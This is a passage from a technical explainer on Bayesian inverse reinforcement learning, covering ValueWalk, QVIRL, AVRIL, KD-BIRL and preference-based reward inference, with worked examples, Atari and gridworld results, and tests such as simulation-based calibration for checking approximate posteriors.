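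On the 144-state grid, ValueWalk was over 300 times faster than PolicyWalk per effective sample, but it is still slow on larger problems. Bajgar and colleagues ran it on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum, and landing a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander). ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL, even though ValueWalk's networks were much smaller. Its networks had one layer of eight units for the pole and two layers of 24 for the spacecraft, while AVRIL's had two layers of 64 for every task.

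Both methods came close to the demonstrator's performance with 15 demonstrated trajectories, but ValueWalk needed fewer. It also gave more sensible predictions when data were scarce. In Lunar Lander, which has four actions, AVRIL initially gave the demonstrator's held-out actions an average log probability of about −10, equivalent to a probability of 0.00005. ValueWalk's predictions became more accurate and more certain as it received more trajectories, while AVRIL's often became less certain, which suggests it had overfitted the first few.

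### QVIRL: a joint Gaussian over Q-values

QVIRL, from August 2026, replaces ValueWalk's sampling with variational inference. A neural network takes a state-action pair and returns the mean and standard deviation of the pair's Q-value, along with an embedding (a list of numbers). The Q-values of two pairs are more strongly correlated when their embeddings are closer. These outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over the Q-values of any set of pairs.

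The correlations matter because behaviour reveals the gaps between Q-values much better than their overall level. Suppose the Q-values for staying and moving in B each have a standard deviation of 3. If their correlation is 0.98, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.6. If we treated them as independent, that standard deviation would be 4.2, and we would be far less certain about which action is better.

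A reward calculated from these Q-values would also be Gaussian, but for the maximum in the Bellman equation. QVIRL handles it with a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two Gaussian variables with means μ_1 and μ_2, whose difference has a standard deviation of ω, the mean of the larger one is exactly

μ_1 Φ(ν) + μ_2 Φ(−ν) + ω φ(ν), with ν = (μ_1 − μ_2)/ω,

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. A similar formula gives the variance. QVIRL approximates the maximum by a Gaussian with this mean and variance. With more than two actions, it adds them one at a time.

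Suppose the Q-values in B have means of 10 and 9.1 and ω = 1. The expected maximum is then 10.10, slightly above 10 because moving might turn out to be better. The mean reward for staying in B is 10 − 0.9 × 10.10 = 0.91. A simpler alternative, which Bajgar and colleagues call "max-mean", uses the distribution of the action with the higher mean. It gives a reward of 1 here, which is slightly too high. They recommend starting with max-mean when reimplementing QVIRL, since it usually works well.

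The likelihood requires a second approximation, because the average of a softmax over Gaussian Q-values has no known formula. Bajgar and colleagues use one from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*. With two actions, it is

p(a|s) ≈ sigmoid(α μ / √(1 + 3α²ω²/π²)),

where μ is the mean gap in favour of a and ω its standard deviation. Uncertainty about the gap works like a lower α, pulling the prediction towards one half. For α = 1, μ = 0.9 and ω = 1, the formula gives 0.687, while numerical integration gives 0.679. If we ignored the uncertainty, we would get 0.711.

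With more actions, the formula compares each action with every other, and the resulting probabilities may not sum exactly to one. Lu and colleagues rescale them so that they do, but the formula in the QVIRL paper omits this step. The approximation is exact when the Q-values are certain, but Lu and colleagues leave the size of its error in other cases to future work.

### An average in the wrong place

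QVIRL's training objective sums the logs of these averaged probabilities and subtracts the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reward distribution and the prior. Bajgar and colleagues describe it as similar to the evidence lower bound, but that bound averages the log probability over the possible Q-values, whereas QVIRL takes the log of the average probability. QVIRL therefore treats each choice as if the demonstrator had drawn new Q-values before making it.

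This difference matters when there is a lot of data. Suppose d has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, α = 1, and 80% of a huge number of choices lead to B. The true posterior concentrates at d = 1.54. QVIRL's objective only requires the average probability of heading for B to be 0.8, and a wide distribution can achieve that too. The optimum is whichever normal distribution meets this requirement and is closest to the prior. That distribution has a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 2.4, and further demonstrations wouldn't narrow it.

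QVIRL came close to ValueWalk's posterior in grid worlds where it had at most 25 observed choices, too few to expose this problem. The usual remedy is to sample Q-values during training and average the log-likelihoods. Bajgar and colleagues tried this, but it was slow and unstable, and they didn't tune it extensively.

### Lunar Lander, Highway and Atari

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on Lunar Lander and on Highway, a driving simulator in which the agent changes lanes and speed among other cars. QVIRL reached the demonstrator's performance with fewer trajectories than AVRIL, IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up once they had 15 trajectories in Lunar Lander and three in Highway. Each run took between 2 and 15 minutes on a single processor core, so QVIRL's speed is much closer to AVRIL's than to ValueWalk's.

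They then trained it on screen images from two Atari games, with 20 demonstrated trajectories per game. They describe it as the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to learn from raw pixels, although a preference-based method had already inferred Atari rewards from images in 2019. Training on a graphics processor took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders.

| Average score (standard error) | Pong | Space Invaders |
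|---|---|---|
| QVIRL | 19.7 (0.6) | 701 (42) |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 (0.2) | 740 (31) |
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 (0.8) | 597 (48) |
| AVRIL | −5.2 (9.7) | 658 (34) |

The differences in score between QVIRL and IQ-Learn are smaller than their combined standard errors, so QVIRL adds an estimate of uncertainty without a clear loss in performance. However, these scores are weak evidence about the inferred rewards, because behavioural cloning does almost as well in Pong without inferring a reward.

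QVIRL also predicted held-out actions much better than the other methods. In Pong, its average log-likelihood was −2.09, compared with −12.43 for IQ-Learn. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since log-likelihood heavily penalizes confident mistakes. QVIRL averages its predictions over uncertain Q-values, which makes its mistakes less confident, while the other methods predict from single estimates.

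A small grid shows how an agent can use the uncertainty. The agent knows the reward of every tile except one, which lies on the shortest route from the agent's corner to the goal. After a single demonstration by another route, cutting through the unknown tile is worth 8.0 under the posterior mean, compared with 5.2 for going around. A cautious agent that plans with the mean minus two standard deviations goes around, because cutting through is then worth only 2.7.

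### What the Q-value methods need

All three methods need information about where actions lead, because the reward for an action depends on the value of the next state. We can average over the possible next states exactly if we have a transition model, or sample them if we have a simulator. Without either, we have to use the next state recorded in the data, as AVRIL does.

A single recorded next state is enough to compute the implied reward in a deterministic world, but it causes an error in a random one. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that one sample gives the right value on average, but squaring the result introduces a bias. Suppose an action with a true reward of 0 leads to A or B with equal probability, and their values are 9 and 10. The implied reward is 0.45 when the next state is A and −0.45 when it is B. These average to 0, but their squares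 average to 0.2. A Gaussian prior centred on 0 penalises the squared reward, so it favours Q-functions that give the possible next states similar values, even if the demonstrator cares about the difference.

Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions from other sources to cover actions the demonstrator never took. These transitions only have to show where actions lead, so they can come from an agent following any policy, even a random one, and its reward doesn't need to be known.

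KD-BIRL has almost the opposite requirements.

| Information | AVRIL, ValueWalk and QVIRL | KD-BIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Where actions lead | A transition model, a simulator or recorded next states | Nothing extra if training demonstrations already exist |
| How the demonstrator chooses | The Boltzmann formula with a chosen α | Demonstrators who choose in the same way |
| Known rewards | None | One for each training task |

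Known rewards are usually the hardest of these to obtain. Mandyam and colleagues suggest that hospitals could get them from clinical notes, in which doctors record the goals of treatment, but a stated goal doesn't quantify the doctor's trade-offs. Recorded next states are far more common, because any log of a complete trajectory contains them.

The Q-value methods are more vulnerable to a wrong model of the demonstrator. In their main experiments, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the α that had generated the demonstrations. This was as favourable as Mandyam and colleagues' use of matching training demonstrators. In a separate test with the wrong α, overestimating the demonstrator's reliability generally did more harm than slightly underestimating it. With few demonstrations, QVIRL predicted the best action most accurately when α was deliberately set too low.

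### Asking for preferences instead

An observer who can ask people for judgements may not need Q-values at all. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, infer rewards from pairs of trajectories in which someone has marked the better one. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, develops the ranking approach that Brown and Niekum had presented the year before. The probability that someone prefers trajectory j to trajectory i is

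exp(αG_j) / [exp(αG_i) + exp(αG_j)],

where G_i and G_j are the trajectories' total rewards without discounting, and α now measures the reliability of the judgements. The normaliser has only two terms, so no forward solve is needed. In the two-state world, if two trajectories have the same length and one spends three more steps in B, someone with d = 1 and α = 1 prefers it with probability sigmoid(3) = 0.95. The calculation needs no transition model either.

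For Atari, Brown and colleagues ranked 12 mediocre demonstrations by their true scores, which gave 66 pairs. A network first compressed each screen into 64 features, and the reward was a weighted sum of these. Agents trained on the posterior mean reward beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout, they scored 391 on average, while no demonstration had scored above 32.

Whether preferences are better than ordinary demonstrations depends on how good the demonstrator is. In small grid worlds, ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than the preference method when it had more than five optimal demonstrations and no human rankings. When the demonstrations were suboptimal but ranked, the preference method always did significantly better.

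The posterior can also be used to detect when an agent is exploiting a mistake in the inferred reward. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out, collecting a small predicted reward at every step. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best trained policy in the test, although its true score was 0. But the fifth percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, against 31.5 for the trained policy, so a cautious user would have rejected the do-nothing policy.

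The same check was misleading in Breakout. A policy that never released the ball had a fifth percentile of 1.0, while a policy that scored 401 had a fifth percentile of −370, probably because the higher-scoring policy hit bricks that no demonstration had reached. Brown and colleagues then added one trajectory from each policy to the rankings and ran the inference again. The fifth percentile rose to 289 for the policy that scored 401 and fell to −13.5 for the one that never released the ball.

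## Checking an approximate posterior

A sampler with an inaccurate likelihood still returns a posterior, and nothing in its output shows the problem. Together, five tests detect most of the errors described so far.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with exact MCMC in a small world | Any error in that world's posterior | Errors that only appear in larger worlds |
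| Draw rewards from the prior and check coverage | Posteriors that are usually too narrow, too wide or off-centre | A wrong model of the real demonstrator |
| Compare the posterior with the prior | Rewards that the data never informed | Whether the data or the method was at fault |
| Change the bandwidth and drop training tasks | Conclusions that rest on one setting or one task | Errors that all the settings share |
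| Score held-out actions | A model that doesn't fit the demonstrator | Wrong rewards that predict the same actions |

### Why expected value difference is not enough

The overconfident kernel posterior for the ten snapshots scored better than the exact posterior on expected value difference (EVD), the true reward lost by planning with an inferred one. That comparison used a single true reward, but the problem remains when the true reward varies. Suppose that in the two-state world d is either 1 or −1, and the exact posterior gives these values probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A reward drawn from this posterior has the wrong sign with probability 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.21, so the average EVD is 9 × 0.21 = 1.9. A posterior that puts all its probability on d = 1 has the wrong sign 12% of the time, yet it scores better, with an average EVD of 9 × 0.12 = 1.1.

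Planning with the posterior mean minimises the expected loss. So if the true rewards are drawn from the prior, replacing the exact posterior with its mean cannot raise the average expected value difference (EVD) in any world.

Mandyam and colleagues also plot their posteriors against the true reward, and describe a perfect posterior as one whose density peaks at that reward in every state. This standard too favors overconfident posteriors, because the true reward should fall outside even an exact posterior's 90% interval one time in ten.

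*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) shows why comparing a posterior with a single known true value can't establish whether the posterior is correct. In its example, the true mean is 0 and the one observation is 2.1. The correct posterior centres on 1.05 and seems to miss the true mean. A faulty program that assumes ten times the variance gives a much wider posterior, which seems to include it.

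### Comparing with exact MCMC in a small world

The most direct test is to run the approximate method where exact sampling is feasible and compare the two sets of samples. The exact sampler needs to be checked first, commonly with R̂, which compares the variation between several chains with the variation within each and is close to 1 when the chains agree. In a 2024 test on nine states, Bajgar and colleagues got an R̂ of at most 1.01 for every reward.

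We should compare whole distributions, because means can agree by chance, as they did for the ten snapshots with h′ = 0.05. One suitable measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

Comparing one reward at a time can still miss errors in how rewards vary together. On the 3 × 3 grid in the 2024 test, the goal's reward could be positive or slightly negative, but it could be negative only if other states' rewards were negative too, since the demonstrator might then be heading to the goal to escape those states. An approximation could match the histograms of all nine rewards and still miss this dependence.

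The small world should have as many unknown rewards as the real problem, even if it has far fewer states, because a kernel estimate that works well with two unknowns may fail with 25.

### Drawing the true reward from the prior

Talts and colleagues' method, simulation-based calibration, needs no exact posterior. For Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, it works as follows:

1. Draw a reward from the prior.
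2. Simulate demonstrations from a demonstrator with that reward.
3. Run the approximate method on them and keep, say, 19 roughly independent posterior samples.
4. Count how many samples fall below the true value of the quantity of interest, such as d. This count is the rank, from 0 to 19.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

By Bayes' theorem, p(R) p(D|R) = p(D) p(R|D). So, given the demonstrations, the reward that generated them is a draw from the exact posterior. If the 19 samples also come from that posterior, the true reward is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It should then fall outside the range of the samples 10% of the time, so that range is a 90% interval.

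The shape of the histogram helps diagnose the error. Posteriors that are too narrow put too many ranks at both ends, giving a U shape. Posteriors that are too wide give a hump in the middle, and posteriors centered too low give too many high ranks. Correlated MCMC samples can also give a U shape, so it doesn't prove that the likelihood is wrong until we have thinned the samples.

With 1,000 simulations, the measured coverage of a correct 90% interval has a standard error of about one percentage point. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) uses 1,000 simulations with 500 posterior samples each. For KD-BIRL, each simulation requires solving the forward problem once to generate the demonstrator's behaviour, then running the sampler once. All simulations use the same training demonstrations.

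A method that ignores the data and returns the prior passes this test if we rank only the rewards, because the true reward is also a draw from the prior. KD-BIRL does almost this when h′ is very wide. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) solve the problem by also ranking the likelihood of the data. If the posterior ignores the data, the true reward usually gives the data a higher likelihood than the samples do, so its ranks cluster near the top.

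In their test on a model with two unknown means and three observations, ranking the likelihood took a handful of simulations to detect a posterior equal to the prior, and about 20 to detect one that ignored one of the three observations. When the posterior ignored one observation out of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations. Ranking the likelihood, the sum of the means, or their difference also detected a posterior with the right distribution for each mean but the wrong correlation between them. In the two-state world, we should therefore rank r_B − r_A as well as the two rewards.

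For KD-BIRL, this test should use the exact likelihood. With ten training rewards on the 144-state grid, the kernel likelihood is constant in 135 directions, so ranking its values can't reveal information the method has lost in those directions. The exact likelihood requires a forward solve for every sample, so 1,000 simulations with 19 samples each need about 20,000 solves, which take about five minutes.

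Simulation-based calibration tests only whether the computation is correct on average over the prior. Talts and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee that the posterior covers the truth for any particular data set, or that the model fits reality. The observer who inferred d = −0.66 from a demonstrator with a habit of staying would have passed this test, because the simulated demonstrators wouldn't have had the habit.

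### Comparing the posterior with the prior

For each reward, we can divide the posterior's standard deviation by the prior's. A ratio near 1, with little change in the mean, suggests that the demonstrations had no effect on our estimate of that reward. This test takes seconds and would show that two training rewards can't inform four cells.

We also need to test combinations of rewards. Suppose r_A and r_B have uniform priors between 0 and 1, and the data establish that they are exactly equal. Each reward's posterior is still uniform between 0 and 1, so both ratios are 1, although we know d perfectly.

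Some combinations of rewards should have the same distribution in the posterior as in the prior. In the two-state world, with independent normal priors of equal variance, the sum r_A + r_B is independent of d, so observed choices carry no information about it. A program that dropped the normaliser would push the sum upwards. KD-BIRL with the training rewards (0,1) and (0,−1) would usually shift it too, because its likelihood would depend only on r_B.

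A ratio of 1 doesn't show why the estimate of a state's reward failed to improve on the prior. The demonstrator may never have gone near that state, or the training rewards may all have had the same value there. Comparing the approximate posterior with the exact one in a small world can distinguish between these causes.

### Changing the bandwidth and dropping training tasks

Mandyam and colleagues leave it to future work to establish how the distances and bandwidths affect the quality of the posterior, but a user can at least measure their effect in a given problem. For the ten snapshots, halving and doubling h′ gives the following results.

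| Reward bandwidth h′ | Probability that B is better | Mean of d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

All three settings favour B, so the choice of setting hardly matters to a user who only needs to know which state is better. But the probability that A is better ranges from 8% to 29%, and reporting only the middle row would hide this range. Because h′ is a variance in this kernel, halving it narrows the bumps by a factor of only 1.4, and halving their width requires dividing h′ by four.

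This test can't identify the right setting. It also misses any error that all the settings share, such as treating a trajectory as independent snapshots.

Leaving out one training task at a time shows whether the posterior depends heavily on a single task, as it always will when there are few tasks. If we remove either training reward in the two-state example, the likelihood is constant and the posterior equals the prior. The sepsis experiment had four training rewards for three weights, so removing any one reward leaves a direction in weight space in which only the prior matters.

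The omitted task is more useful as a test task. We know its reward, so we can run KD-BIRL on its demonstrations and check whether the 90% intervals contain that reward. This is the only calibration test here that works with existing data and without a simulator. However, four tasks give only four trials. For a single weight, a method whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 52% of the time would still pass all four trials about 7% of the time, and a correct method would fail at least one about a third of the time. An omitted reward at the edge of the training set is also harder to infer than one surrounded by others.

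### Scoring held-out actions

The last test is to hold out some of the demonstrator's trajectories and measure the average log probability that the posterior gives to their actions. Because the demonstrator really made these choices, the test can detect a wrong model of the demonstrator, which simulation-based calibration can't.

Grouping the actions by state makes the check much more sensitive. Over one long trajectory, the demonstrator with a habit of staying chose B 71.1% of the time, exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts for the true d of 1. But the model predicts 71.1% from each state, whereas the demonstrator chose B 35.5% of the time from A and 85.5% from B. The overall average hides this misfit. If all the observations come from A, however, the model fits them perfectly with d = −0.66, and grouping by state would not reveal the error.

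### One hundred gridworlds

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues applied several of these tests to QVIRL and AVRIL, two methods that approximate the posterior with variational inference. The reference posterior consisted of 5,000 samples from ValueWalk, an MCMC method. They generated 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds and drew each state's reward from a normal distribution. In each world, a Boltzmann demonstrator with α = 2 provided five demonstrations of at most five steps, so the demonstrations showed choices in at most 25 of the 64 states.

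| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance to ValueWalk's posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance between predicted policy and ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
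| True return when planning with the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

The returns are on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100.

AVRIL's intervals are much too narrow. If they were centred correctly and the errors were normally distributed, 52% coverage would mean they were less than half as wide as they should be. AVRIL and QVIRL might still look similar if only their predicted policies were compared, because AVRIL's policy is only slightly further from ValueWalk's than QVIRL's is.

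QVIRL's excellent coverage is weak evidence here, because a method that ignored the demonstrations would also have had about 90% coverage. The log densities fit a prior with a standard deviation of 3, which would have scored about −2.52 on its own. Even ValueWalk therefore learned very little about a typical state from the demonstrations. QVIRL's distance of 0.49 and its return are better evidence that it learned something. The distance reflects a real but modest error, since two sets of 5,000 independent samples from such a prior would differ by about 0.08. A row for the prior would have made the table easier to interpret.

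The error seems to lie partly in the tails. Bajgar and colleagues also computed cautious policies, meant to do well in the worst 10% of cases. Under ValueWalk's posterior, QVIRL's cautious policy earned 49.7 in those cases, while ValueWalk's own earned 62.1.

ValueWalk's 88.8% is three standard errors below 90%. One possible reason is that the states with the highest rewards were always terminal. Knowing which states are terminal therefore gives evidence about their rewards, but the prior doesn't include this information. Simulation-based calibration requires the true rewards to follow the prior that the methods assume, and here they don't quite follow it.

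### AVRIL's penalty weight

AVRIL approximated the posterior badly even though Bajgar and colleagues chose its penalty weight λ by minimising the distance to ValueWalk's posterior on ten separate gridworlds. A user without an exact posterior can't choose λ this way.

In Chan and van der Schaar's objective, a large λ collapses the posterior, a small one returns the prior, and no value in between is right for every state. In the simple case worked out earlier, AVRIL keeps a fraction 1 − λ of the prior variance. A state the demonstrations give no information about should keep all of it, which requires λ = 0, while a state whose variance should fall to a tenth requires λ = 0.9. At λ = 0.5, even correctly centred 90% intervals contain the true value only about 76% of the time in the first state, but almost always in the second. The best compromise also changes as demonstrations accumulate.

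The accuracy of an approximate posterior matters when an agent uses its uncertainty to decide what to ask. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) chose the starting states from which a demonstration would be most informative. They found AVRIL's uncertainty estimates unreliable for this purpose, so they used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead. They give no figures, but the 2026 experiments support this finding. With up to 30 requests for demonstrations, QVIRL did almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten.

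### The missing test of KD-BIRL

The 2026 comparison doesn't include KD-BIRL, but adding it to the same 100 gridworlds would take little computation. Each world has its own terminal states, so each needs its own training demonstrations, from Boltzmann demonstrators with α = 2. With 64 unknown rewards, KD-BIRL needs at least 65 training reward functions to learn about every direction in reward space. Even with 1,000 per world, the forward solves for all 100 worlds would take about three minutes in total. The demonstrations are trajectories, so KD-BIRL should use the estimated probabilities of actions given states.

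A kernel estimate will probably do badly with 64 unknowns, and we might miss this by checking only coverage if the posterior stayed close to the prior. A second version should so describe the reward by three feature weights, which is closer to how Mandyam and colleagues recommend using the method. Trying every combination of 40 values per weight takes 64,000 forward solves, or about two minutes per world. The resulting Q-values give a nearly exact posterior for any demonstrations in that world, so we could simulate 1,000 demonstrators and compare KD-BIRL with that posterior for each. Repeating this with four to 1,000 training rewards and ten to 1,000 observed choices would show how much training data the method needs before we can trust its intervals.
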